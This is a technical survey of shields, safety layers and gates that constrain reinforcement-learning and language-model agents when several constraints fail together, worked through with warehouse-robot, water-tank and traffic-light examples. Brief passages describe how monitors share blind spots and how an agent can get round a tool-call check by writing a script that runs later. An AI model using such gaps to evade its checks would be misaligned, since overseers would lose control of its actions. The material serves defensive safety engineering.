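# Shields, safety layers and gates for learning agents when several constraints fail at once

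## What shields, safety layers and gates do, and what it means for constraints to fail together

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action, and then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward. To learn which actions lead to high rewards, the agent has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration.

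Many systems also have hard constraints, which must hold at every step and not just on average. For example, a cooling plant must stay below a temperature limit, and a robot arm must stay within its torque limits. Shields, safety layers and gates sit between the agent and the world and change or refuse actions that would break such a constraint. They often come with a proof that they work, but some of these proofs hold only if problems occur one at a time. On a real machine, several can occur at once.

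### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

A simpler approach subtracts points from the reward whenever the agent breaks a constraint. This fails for a hard constraint, because the agent has to break it repeatedly before the penalty can lower the value it assigns to the actions that led to the violation. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tested this approach on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a bounded region. They applied a penalty similar in size to the task's reward whenever the object came within a set margin of the boundary, and they tried six margins with ten random seeds each. A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin, and the best margin differed from task to task.

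Longer training does not necessarily fix this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) put an agent on slippery tiles beside lava. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A penalty discourages a violation but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a shortcut earns a robot 1 extra point per trip and ends in a collision once in 200 trips. With a penalty of 100 points per collision, the robot loses an average of half a point per trip, so the best policy still takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 reverses the choice, but the agent learns about the penalty from collisions it has already had. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimization, notes that with smooth penalties the penalised problem typically matches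 the constrained one only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients bring noisier gradients and overcautious behaviour. Limiting the expected cost instead doesn't guarantee safety on individual runs either, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

Another limit is that fixed reward weights sometimes cannot single out a policy that meets requirements on long-run averages. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and cross another area to move between them. If one region has a higher weight in the reward, the best policy never visits the other. If the weights are equal, policies that meet the requirement at best tie with policies that do not.

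Penalties remain useful as a supplement to a check that keeps the system safe. In experiments for *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that training improved when they added a penalty each time the safety check had to step in.

### Shields, safety layers and gates

These devices enforce safety properties, which are conditions whose every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a water tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The requirement that a robot eventually reach its destination is not a safety property, because at any moment the robot could still reach it later. A specification usually combines several properties, and a run must satisfy them all.

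A shield restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a specification holds. Engineers compute it from the specification and a model of the environment. The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. For example, a robot at full speed a metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes may no longer be able to stop it in time. The shield therefore keeps the agent inside the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy can satisfy the specification forever, whatever the environment does. Engineers find this region by solving a game between the agent and its environment. Checking at each step that the agent will stay in the region is then enough to make the whole run safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that such step-by-step checks are no longer enough when the aim is only to keep the probability of failure below some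 bound.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces the agent's choice only when that choice is unsafe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe the practical tradeoff in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Providing a list requires a learning algorithm that accepts a set of forbidden actions as an extra input. Replacing unsafe choices is easier to add to an existing system, but it can disrupt learning unless the training procedure credits the reward to the action that was actually carried out.

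When there are several constraints, the list of safe actions contains only those that are safe for all of them, so it is empty when the constraints conflict. A corrector instead has to produce a single action, and a correction for one constraint may break another.

A safety layer corrects continuous actions such as speeds and forces. In the version Dalal and colleagues built, the layer takes the policy's action and makes the smallest change that a model learned from logged data predicts will satisfy the constraints.

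"Gate" is the broader term for any check that allows or refuses an action or a change before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates on the tool calls of language-model agents, such as sending an email or transferring money. Ray's gate can allow a call, block it or substitute another, and must do so before the irreversible step. A shield is one kind of gate. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that accept or reject changes a system proposes to its own parameters.

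### Five meanings of "several violations at once"

The phrase can describe five situations, and a device that copes with one may fail in another. A single robot can get into all of them. It works in a warehouse with a wall to the east, a charger to the south-west, and a radio transmitter to the south-east, behind the wall. Its action is a displacement of *a* metres east and *b* metres north. Three limits apply:

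- the wall requires *a* ≤ 1;
- the radio signal holds while *b* − *a* ≤ 1, because going north or west takes the robot away from the transmitter;
- the battery covers the way back to the charger while *a* + *b* ≤ *c*, where *c* shrinks as the charge runs down.

Let *c* be 1, and let the policy propose the displacement (1.5, 1). The robot would hit the wall, since 1.5 exceeds 1, and would strand itself, since 2.5 exceeds 1, but it would keep its signal. **The proposed action breaks several constraints**. The nearest permitted action is (0.75, 0.25), where only the battery limit restricts the robot, which is still a quarter of a metre within the wall limit.

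A constraint is active when it has a positive multiplier at the corrected action, so that it helps determine the correction. In the case just given, two constraints were violated but only one was active. The number of active constraints can also be larger than the number violated. If the battery is full and the policy proposes (0.5, 3), only the radio limit is broken, because 3 − 0.5 is 2.5. The nearest action that meets the radio limit is (1.25, 2.25), which is a quarter of a metre past the wall limit. The nearest action that meets both limits is (1, 2), so **several constraints are active at the corrected action** although the proposal broke only one. An engineer therefore can't work out how many constraints will be active by counting the broken ones. This matters because Dalal and colleagues derive their quick formula for the correction by assuming that at most one constraint is active.

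A second error can also occur before the shield has recovered from the first. Suppose the policy steers out of radio range, and the shield overrides it and needs three steps before it can hand back control. During the second step, the policy proposes driving into the wall. No single action has broken two constraints, and a permitted action exists throughout, but the errors overlap in time. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes shields that may depart from the original output for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If another violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the properties but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

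Now the robot is in an east-west aisle, so *b* is 0, at the very edge of radio range and low on charge. Keeping the signal requires *a* ≥ 0. Keeping enough charge to return requires *a* ≤ −1, a move of at least a metre towards the charger. Either limit is easy to meet alone, but **no action satisfies every constraint**. This is a failure of joint feasibility, and it would occur whatever action the policy proposed. Even standing still would leave the robot without enough charge for the trip back.

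In the remaining situation, **several monitors miss the same bad action**, which can happen even when only one constraint is broken. Suppose two monitors use the same camera to judge whether the way is clear, and a glass wall blocks it. If each monitor misses one obstacle in ten and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a hundred. If both rely on an image in which the glass does not show, the joint rate can stay at one in ten. Ray proves a general form of this limit for cases where the gate's decisions do not alter what the agent proposes next. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a minimum false alarm rate that no ensemble of judges using only that information can beat. A second monitor may bring the system closer to that minimum, but getting below it requires evidence that the first monitor did not have, such as a bumper or sonar reading.

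### Three guarantees that can fail separately

Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that no constraint is ever broken, and minimum interference means that the shield changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible. Their example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that kept all the lights red forever would satisfy all three properties but would be useless. Scrivens likewise observes that a gate that rejects every proposed modification has zero risk but never lets the system improve. Ray treats the two requirements separately, calling them soundness and transparency.

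The third guarantee is that a permitted action exists at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues include it in their definition of correctness, but it is better to track it separately when constraints conflict. A shield that returns an empty list to the robot in the aisle has approved no unsafe action and blocked no action it could have allowed, but it leaves the robot with nothing to do while its battery drains.

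When no safe action exists, what happens next depends on the design. Könighofer and colleagues remark that formally no shield can exist in that case, and that the practical course is to lower the requirements if possible. Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the least unsafe actions available, which gives the agent actions to choose from but gives up the promised safety level. Krasowski and colleagues describe correctors based on predictive control that reuse the previous step's plan when the current problem has no solution. Ray's gates have a simpler fallback, which is to block the tool call. Blocking has no outside effect, so it cannot complete a violation of a safety property, and it can serve as a fallback for every such policy at once. That argument leaves out the delays and retries that a block may cause.

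Correctness can also fail while the other two guarantees appear to hold. In the radio example, the correction to (1.25, 2.25) gives the robot a definite action. It also looks like the gentler intervention, because it lies 1.06 metres from the policy's proposal, while the right answer lies 1.12 metres away. But it puts the robot past the wall limit.

### Premises that most of the proofs share

Krasowski and colleagues give the usual argument as an induction. The system starts in a safe state that has at least one verified action. A verified action leads only to safe states that also have a verified action, so the system can always continue. The proof doesn't cover a robot that is already sliding towards the wall when it starts, because that starting state isn't safe.

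The second step needs a correct model. The model can be much coarser than reality, as long as it covers everything the real system can do that is relevant to safety. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any run in which the environment departs from the model counts as a win for the shield, so the proof guarantees nothing about such runs. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Physical AI* singles out contact-heavy manipulation as a case where a faithful model is hard to get.

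The argument also needs complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the device. This is fairly easy to arrange for a robot with one motor controller, but software agents have more ways around the device. *ActPlane* (2026), which moves enforcement into the operating system, gives the example of an agent that writes a script and runs it later. A check on tool calls can detect that the script started, but not that the script made a commit to a code repository. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the position of the enforcement boundary determines which operations a check can observe and which effects it can block.

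A single-violation assumption is a further premise that rules out two failures at once, whether two active constraints or a second error during recovery. Not every proof needs it. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are built from the whole specification, so their proof holds however many properties an action would break. Where a proof does need the assumption, the other premises cannot replace it. The robot's correction ran past the wall limit even though the starting state was safe, the model was exact, and every action went through the safety layer.

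## Computing one shield for all constraints together

Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the single-violation assumption by first merging all the constraints into one. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. An agent operates the valve and learns which water levels keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

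### From constraints to a game

The first step is to turn each constraint into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. At each time step, the automaton reads the latest observation and action and moves to its next state. Some states are safe, and a run that reaches any other state has broken the constraint.

An automaton for the water-level limits needs only one safe state and one error state, because checking the limits requires no memory. Whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long it has been open, so the automaton for the valve rule has to track time. It can use six safe states: open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and the same for closed.

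A further automaton models the environment. For the tank, it describes how the water level can change when the valve is open or closed.

Each state of the product consists of one state from each constraint's automaton and one from the model, and it is safe only if every constraint's automaton is in a safe state. The tank's product has 602 states. This figure counts all the error states as one, and likewise all the states in which the water has done something the model rules out.

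The product defines a game between the environment and the agent. In each turn the environment picks an observation, and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the calculation ignores how likely each event is. Shields that bound the probability of failure relax this worst-case assumption.

### The winning region and the permitted actions

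The algorithm finds the winning region by removing, in rounds, the safe states from which the environment can force an error later:

- *W*₀ contains all the safe combined states.
- *W*ₖ₊₁ contains each state in *W*ₖ from which, whatever observation the environment picks, the agent has some action that leads to a state in *W*ₖ.

The sets can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The set that remains, *W*, is the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation working backwards from the error states, and note that it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. In their example, a delivery drone flies north or east between buildings, and the wind can push it north-east instead. The first round marks the cells from which the wind can force the drone into a building in one step, whichever way it heads. The second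 round adds the cells from which the wind can force it into a marked cell or a building, and a third round completes the set of marked cells.

The last step is to read off the permitted actions. In a state *g* with observation *o*, the shield permits

*P*(*g*, *o*) = {*a* : δ(*g*, *o*, *a*) ∈ *W*},

where δ(*g*, *o*, *a*) is the combined state that follows.

For the tank, this means the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a rule that neither constraint contains by itself. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not. Likewise, the agent may not close the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before it may open the valve again.

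### Why the proof does not depend on the number of violations

Krasowski and colleagues' induction applies directly here. The run starts in *W*, where every state has at least one action that keeps the run in *W*, and the shield permits only such actions. The run therefore never breaks a constraint, and at least one action is always permitted.

This argument does not depend on the number of constraints that a proposed action would break. If *B*₁ to *B*ₙ are the sets of combined states in which constraints 1 to *n* are broken, the game has a single set of error states, the union *B*₁ ∪ … ∪ *B*ₙ. A state belongs to this union whether one constraint has failed or three. The shield blocks any action that leads out of *W*.

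Errors in quick succession make no difference either, because the proof lets the agent propose anything at every step. (Shields that need several steps to recover from an error require a further premise.)

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimum interference. For any action the shield blocks, they construct a second environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every finite sequence of observations that the model allows has a positive probability. If the agent took the blocked action in that environment, it would risk a violation whatever it did afterwards. The observations so far fit both this environment and the real one, so the shield has to block the action. A coarse model therefore leads to more blocking than the real system would need.

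There is also only one such shield for a given model and specification. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, explain that every enforceable safety specification has a unique most permissive controller that never gets stuck. Any other controller that enforces the specification allows a subset of the actions that this one allows. Requirements such as eventually reaching a destination generally have no unique most permissive controller.

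### The first shields for learning agents

Shields already existed for conventional hardware and software when Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning, in work published at the AAAI conference in 2018. They tested the method in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. On a 9×9 grid it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15×9 grid it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent.
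- **A simulated car.** The car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall.
- **The Atari game Seaquest.** A submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. It was not allowed to surface while it had enough oxygen but had not yet picked up a diver.
- **The water tank.** The agent had to obey both the level limits and the valve rule.

Computing the shields took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. The shielded agents broke none of the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding also tended to speed up learning. On the tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score.

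Part of the speed came from a ranking scheme. The agent could submit up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one, so the agent learned about several actions from a single step. On the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the refused ones found the shortest route. The other shielded agents found longer routes, so a shield alone does not lead to a good policy.

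Könighofer and colleagues later ran a similar test with a delivery drone and a second drone, which they modeled as trying to hit the first. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

The evidence that the method handles combinations of constraints comes from the proof. The experiments add little evidence about simultaneous violations, because they do not separate the steps on which one constraint was at risk from those on which several were. In Seaquest, the two rules cannot conflict, because the ban on surfacing lapses when oxygen is low.

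### Why separate shields cannot simply be intersected

Computing one shield per constraint and allowing only the actions that all of them permit avoids the product. None of these actions breaks a constraint on the next step, but the agent can still reach a state where no action is allowed.

Suppose an agent in state *p* can either stay or enter state *s*, where it has two actions. Action L breaks constraint A, and action R breaks constraint B. The winning region for A alone includes *s* because the agent can choose R there, and the winning region for B alone includes *s* because the agent can choose L. A shield computed for either constraint alone therefore lets the agent enter *s*.

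| State | Shield for A permits | Shield for B permits | Both permit | Joint shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | stay, enter | stay, enter | stay, enter | stay |
| *s* | R | L | nothing | (outside the winning region) |

In the joint game, L and R both lead from *s* to error states, so the first round removes *s*. The shield then blocks moves into *s* because it is outside the winning region. State *p* remains because the agent can stay there forever.

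The induction guarantees an action that is safe for A and an action that is safe for B, but these can be different actions, so it doesn't guarantee one that is safe for both. Putting two correcting shields in series doesn't help. The shield for A would change L to R and the shield for B would change R to L, so the agent would break the constraint of whichever shield came first.

The water tank has the same problem. A shield for the level limits alone lets the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can rise to at most 99 in the next second and the agent can then close the valve. A shield for the valve rule alone lets the agent open the valve at any level, provided it has been closed for three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 97 litres and the level reaches 99, the level limits require the valve to close and the valve rule requires it to stay open. The joint shield prevents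 this by blocking the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres or above.

An algorithm can repair the intersection of the separate shields by removing its dead ends. It deletes every state with no permitted action, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the separate shields are as permissive as possible, the result is exactly the joint shield, because they all permit every action used by any controller that respects all the constraints, and the algorithm removes only actions that no such controller could use. If the separate shields are stricter than necessary, the result is still safe but may block safe actions.

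Corsi and colleagues use this repair for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute one shield per obstacle in advance, then combine the relevant ones as obstacles come into view. For 10 obstacles, this takes 10 advance calculations, while preparing a shield for every possible combination would take 1,024. In their tests, computing the initial shields took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch at each step was up to five times slower.

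A newly seen obstacle could still leave the robot outside the winning region of the updated shield. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe. The robot also keeps its current shield until it finds a new one whose winning region includes its state. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, though they call this the most conservative solution.

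### What the product costs

The number of combined states can be as large as the product of the sizes of the model and all the automata. A 1,000-state model with five constraints of four states each can produce 1,000 × 4⁵ combined states, or about a million, and with ten such constraints the number can exceed a billion. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states and that real applications may need far more.

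Only constraints with memory multiply the number of states in this way. A limit that applies at every moment, such as a maximum water level, needs only one safe state. Engineers can also leave out of the model anything that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. The learning agent may also have more states to learn over, because Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that learning still converges assumes that the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

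The computation required grows much faster when the agent cannot tell exactly which state it is in. The shield then has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and even 20 states have more than a million possible subsets.

### Sub-shields for an agent that cannot see its exact state

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide such a problem into smaller models, usually the quadrants of a grid. They compute a sub-shield for each and permit only actions that all relevant sub-shields allow. The table gives some of their computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

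| Task | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 6×6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, 10×10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, 20×20 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evading a faster robot, grid size 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, grid size 10 | 1,861 s | 450 s |

The sub-shields save nothing on the smallest maze, but they save a great deal on larger tasks and make some of them feasible for the first time.

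The safety theorem of Carr and colleagues proves that no sequence of permitted actions reaches a forbidden state. It requires that the smaller models together cover every state, and that each possible starting state counts as a starting state in every smaller model that contains it. The theorem does not prove that a permitted action always exists, since it also holds when no action is permitted. For example, the agent may be unsure whether it is in the left quadrant, where only L is safe, or the right quadrant, where only R is safe. One sub-shield then permits only L and the other only R, so they have no permitted action in common. A single shield for the whole grid would have kept the agent out of that position.

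During training, agents with a single shield or with sub-shields had no violations, while unshielded agents averaged 3,153. Agents with a single shield completed 90% of their training runs and those with sub-shields 75%, but both reached 95% after training. Carr and colleagues attribute the difference during training to sub-shields doing less to push the agent towards its goal. They do not report how often the intersection was empty.

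### Contracts between agents

When several agents act at once, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the team gets the highest reward if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. A central shield would permit all three safe combinations. If each agent has its own shield and must be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, which rules out the team's best combination.

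A contract solves this with promises. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can permit both 0 and 1. The promises may depend on one another circularly, so Adalat and colleagues check them all together. They build the product of the environment with an automaton for each promise and compute a winning region. In every state of this region, each agent has a non-empty list of allowed actions, and every combination of choices from those lists leads back into the region.

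A contract is valid if the agents' promises together imply the global specification and the starting state is in the winning region. It then follows by induction that the agents stay in the region, so their lists are never empty. For the contract to work without communication, each agent must also be able to determine its own list from what it observes.

The method does not reduce the computation needed for shields, because it builds a full product for each candidate contract whose promises imply the specification. In a task with a line of cars, the search considered 12,001 candidates and approved 22. Excluding the search, training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields.

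Computing one shield for all constraints together allows the agents a wider choice of actions. In three of the six test environments, no set of independent local shields could enforce the chosen specification. One of these was a warehouse where a robot carrying a requested shelf can get stuck behind an unloaded robot, and the two have to make compatible moves in the same step. No move by the unloaded robot is safe against everything the other might do, so an independent shield could leave it with no permitted moves.

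### Local shields that can run out of actions

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that cannot communicate and see only part of their surroundings. Each agent's shield tracks every situation that fits what the agent has observed, and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If no action qualifies, the shield reports a failure. Yang and Yoshida use a model checker, a program that explores all the possible behaviours of a model, to calculate the highest and lowest probability of failure in a particular case. They do not prove that failure is impossible in general.

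They tested two shields with agents that moved at random on small grids. These are the results for three agents on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles:

| Shield | How far agents can see | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

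The cautious shield never fails because it often makes the agents stay where they are. Only two agents in the same cell count as a collision, so staying still is a fallback in every possible situation. The permissive shield can still fail. For each possible situation, it selects the largest set of combined moves that the agents can choose from independently. This set may leave out staying still, so the sets for different situations may have no combined move in common. Agents that see further can rule out more situations, which makes failure less likely. Yang and Yoshida do not measure any saving in computing time over a central shield.

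### Solving layered constraints in order

Sometimes the constraints form layers. A car must avoid a wall and limit its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) calculate speed, acceleration and jerk from recent positions. A shield for a jerk limit has to remember the last three positions, and a road with 1,000 positions has up to a billion such histories.

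Layered constraints can conflict as A and B do. Suppose a wall stands at position 10, and the car's speed can change by at most 1 cell per step. The car is at position 4, having just moved 4 cells. A shield for the wall alone would classify this state as safe, because without the acceleration limit the car could stop at once, and a shield for the acceleration limit alone doesn't account for the wall. But even under the hardest braking allowed, the car moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1, and hits the wall. From position 3 at the same speed, it would stop at position 9.

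The method of Cano and colleagues first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall. It then adds the speed limit and solves the game again, but only for histories that were winning in the previous round. It adds further constraints in the same way, one per round. Each round enforces the new constraint and all the earlier ones, which separate shields do not do.

The method requires a history that is safe at one layer to remain safe at the layer below when its oldest position is dropped. This holds whenever each layer adds a limit to the previous ones. Cano and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the method gives the same most permissive shield as a single calculation for all the layers, if a shield exists. A history counts as winning only if it has a permitted action, so the car never runs out of actions.

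The time and memory saved by the layered method depend on how many candidate histories the early layers remove. On one large test, where they removed about 90%, the time fell from 48.1 to 19.1 seconds and memory use from 2,465 to 956 megabytes. On a slightly larger test, the single calculation exceeded the one-minute limit, while the layered method took 24.3 seconds. On a test where the early layers removed nothing, the layered method was slightly slower, taking 3.9 seconds instead of 3.7.

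## Shields that assume no second error during recovery

After a shield corrects a learning agent's action, the agent usually observes the resulting state and chooses its next action from there. Other systems continue as if their original output had taken effect. Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for digital circuits that behave this way. In one test, a circuit that grants access to a shared data bus tried to start a new transfer too early, and the shield blocked it. The circuit's internal state still counted through the whole transfer, although the transfer never began.

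The recovery is the period when a system and its surroundings are out of sync. During this period, an output that would otherwise have been right can be wrong, and the shield may have to make further corrections. A *k*-stabilizing shield may change the system's output for at most *k* consecutive steps, starting with the step of the error. This limit depends on the single-violation assumption that the system makes no second error before the recovery ends.

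### Tracking the states the system may be in

Traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway show how the shield works. The specification has three safe states: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both have red). Suppose the farm road has green, no emergency vehicle is coming, and the controller gives green to both roads. The shield can correct this by leaving only the farm road green or by turning both lights red. Either is safe, but the shield has no access to the controller's internal state, so it cannot determine whether to check the next output as if the controller were in F or in B.

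Bloem and colleagues solve this by keeping both states as candidates. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, this would be an error from F but not from B, so the shield drops F and does not count a second error. The shield counts an output as an error only if it is an error from every candidate state, a policy they call "innocent until proved guilty".

The component that does this is the violation monitor. It stores the set of candidates and a counter *c*, which starts at 0. It treats an output as forbidden if it leads out of the winning region, even if no constraint has failed yet. At each step the monitor follows one of four rules:

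1. If at least one candidate allows the output, the monitor moves those candidates forward and drops the others. It lowers *c* by 1 unless *c* is already 0.
2. If every candidate forbids the output and *c* is 0 or 1, the monitor records an error. The new candidates are all the states in the winning region that a different output could have reached, and *c* becomes *k*.
3. If every candidate forbids the output and *c* is above 1, the monitor enters the fail-safe state.
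4. Once in the fail-safe state, the monitor stays there.

The shield may change an output only if *c* is above 0 after the step or the monitor is in the fail-safe state. The table shows the case of *k* = 3 after an error at step 10.

| Step | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* before the step | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| May the shield change the output? | yes | yes | yes | only after a new error | only after a new error |
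| Effect of a second error | – | fail-safe | fail-safe | new recovery | new recovery |

After an error at step *t*, a second error between steps *t* + 1 and *t* + *k* − 1 triggers the fail-safe mode. For *k* = 1 there are no such steps, so a 1-stabilizing shield never enters the fail-safe mode.

The algorithm builds the shield by solving a safety game in which the corrected outputs must satisfy every constraint and must equal the system's outputs whenever no change is allowed. It starts with *k* = 1 and raises *k* until it finds a shield. Because the monitor tracks sets of states, the game can grow exponentially with the size of the specification's automaton. The software found shields with *k* equal to 1 or 2 for six of nine combinations of bus rules and timed out after an hour on the other three.

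The traffic lights need only a 1-stabilizing shield, which the software found in a fraction of a second. Bloem and colleagues tested it on a controller with two deliberate bugs. At step 7, the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield turned both lights red. At step 8, the controller again gave the highway green, which is allowed after both lights have been red, so the shield copied it. A 2-stabilizing shield could have kept the farm road green at step 7, but would then have had to correct the controller again at step 8. At step 12, an emergency vehicle approached and the controller left the farm road green. The shield turned both lights red, which was the only possible correction.

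### What a second error costs

Two constraints that fail in the same step count as one error, because the monitor works on the product of all the constraints' automata and checks only whether the next state is in the winning region. For example, if an emergency vehicle approaches and the controller gives green to both roads, it breaks two rules at once. The shield turns both lights red, and the monitor sets the counter once.

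Only errors in different steps matter, and they affect minimum interference rather than correctness, because the fail-safe mode still enforces every constraint. If the warehouse robot makes a second error during a three-step recovery, it still avoids the wall, but the shield may override the robot's policy for the rest of the run.

Bloem and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that violations are rare. This is reasonable for a finished circuit with an obscure bug, but much less so for a policy early in training, which may propose unsafe actions several times in a row.

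### Properties assumed valid

Another assumption in the same construction can make the shield incorrect. Engineers may list some properties as valid, meaning the system is already known to satisfy them. The algorithm can then ignore any run that breaks one of these properties, which gives it more freedom and can make the shield smaller.

The construction adds a second monitor with a single bit. The bit changes when the system leaves the winning region for the valid properties, and it never changes back. From then on, every state counts as safe in the game, so the shield may output anything, including outputs that break the constraints it was built to enforce.

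Suppose engineers have verified the traffic light controller's design and list "never green for both roads" as valid. A hardware fault then gives green to both roads for one step. This single error voids the proof, so the shield no longer has to correct the output or turn the lights red for emergency vehicles. Its behavior now depends on which winning strategy the algorithm happened to choose.

The list of valid properties was empty in all of Bloem and colleagues' experiments, so their results do not depend on it. Engineers can also leave it empty and have the shield enforce every property, but this gives the algorithm less freedom.

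### Two errors in a row

Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016), in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, show what the fail-safe mode does in practice. A burst error is a series of errors in close succession. Their example has one input bit, two output bits and two safe states, 0 and 1. When the input is 0, both states forbid the output 11. State 1 also forbids 00 whatever the input. For this specification, Bloem and colleagues' method produces a 2-stabilizing shield. The system makes errors at steps 3 and 4:

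| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System's output | 00 | 01 | 10 | **11** | **11** | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The first error sets the older shield's counter to 2, so the second error triggers the fail-safe mode. From step 5 on, the shield outputs 01 whatever the system does. Both safe states allow 10, so the shield could have copied it at steps 5 and 6. At step 7 it cannot copy 00, but only because its repeated output of 01 has kept it in state 1. Copying 10 at step 5 would have led to state 0, which allows 00. The new shield does this and makes no changes after step 4.

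The monitor that Wu and colleagues use starts as a copy of the specification's automaton. The algorithm takes each transition that leads to an unsafe state and redirects it to a new "guessing" state, which stands for all the safe states that a different output could have reached. It repeats this until no transition leads to an unsafe state, so the monitor can follow any sequence of errors without a counter or a fail-safe state. The shield must copy the system's output except when the monitor enters a guessing state.

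The two monitors also count errors differently. Bloem and colleagues' monitor counts an error only if all the candidates forbid the output, whereas Wu and colleagues' monitor counts one if any candidate forbids it. After step 3, for example, the candidates are states 0 and 1. If the system had then output 00, the older monitor would have accepted it because state 0 allows it, but the newer one would have counted an error because state 1 forbids it. The newer shield can therefore change more outputs, including some that may have been correct from the system's actual state.

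Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 27 specifications. The older shields could handle burst errors for 13 of them, and the new ones for all 27. The 14 specifications on which the older shields failed all combined at least three rules for a bus. The table shows some of the results.

| Specification | Older shield handles bursts | Older shield: states | Time | New shield: states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
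| Traffic lights | yes | 7 | 0.1 s | 7 | 0.2 s |
| Bus rules 1, 2 and 4 | no | 61 | 6.3 s | 78 | 2.2 s |
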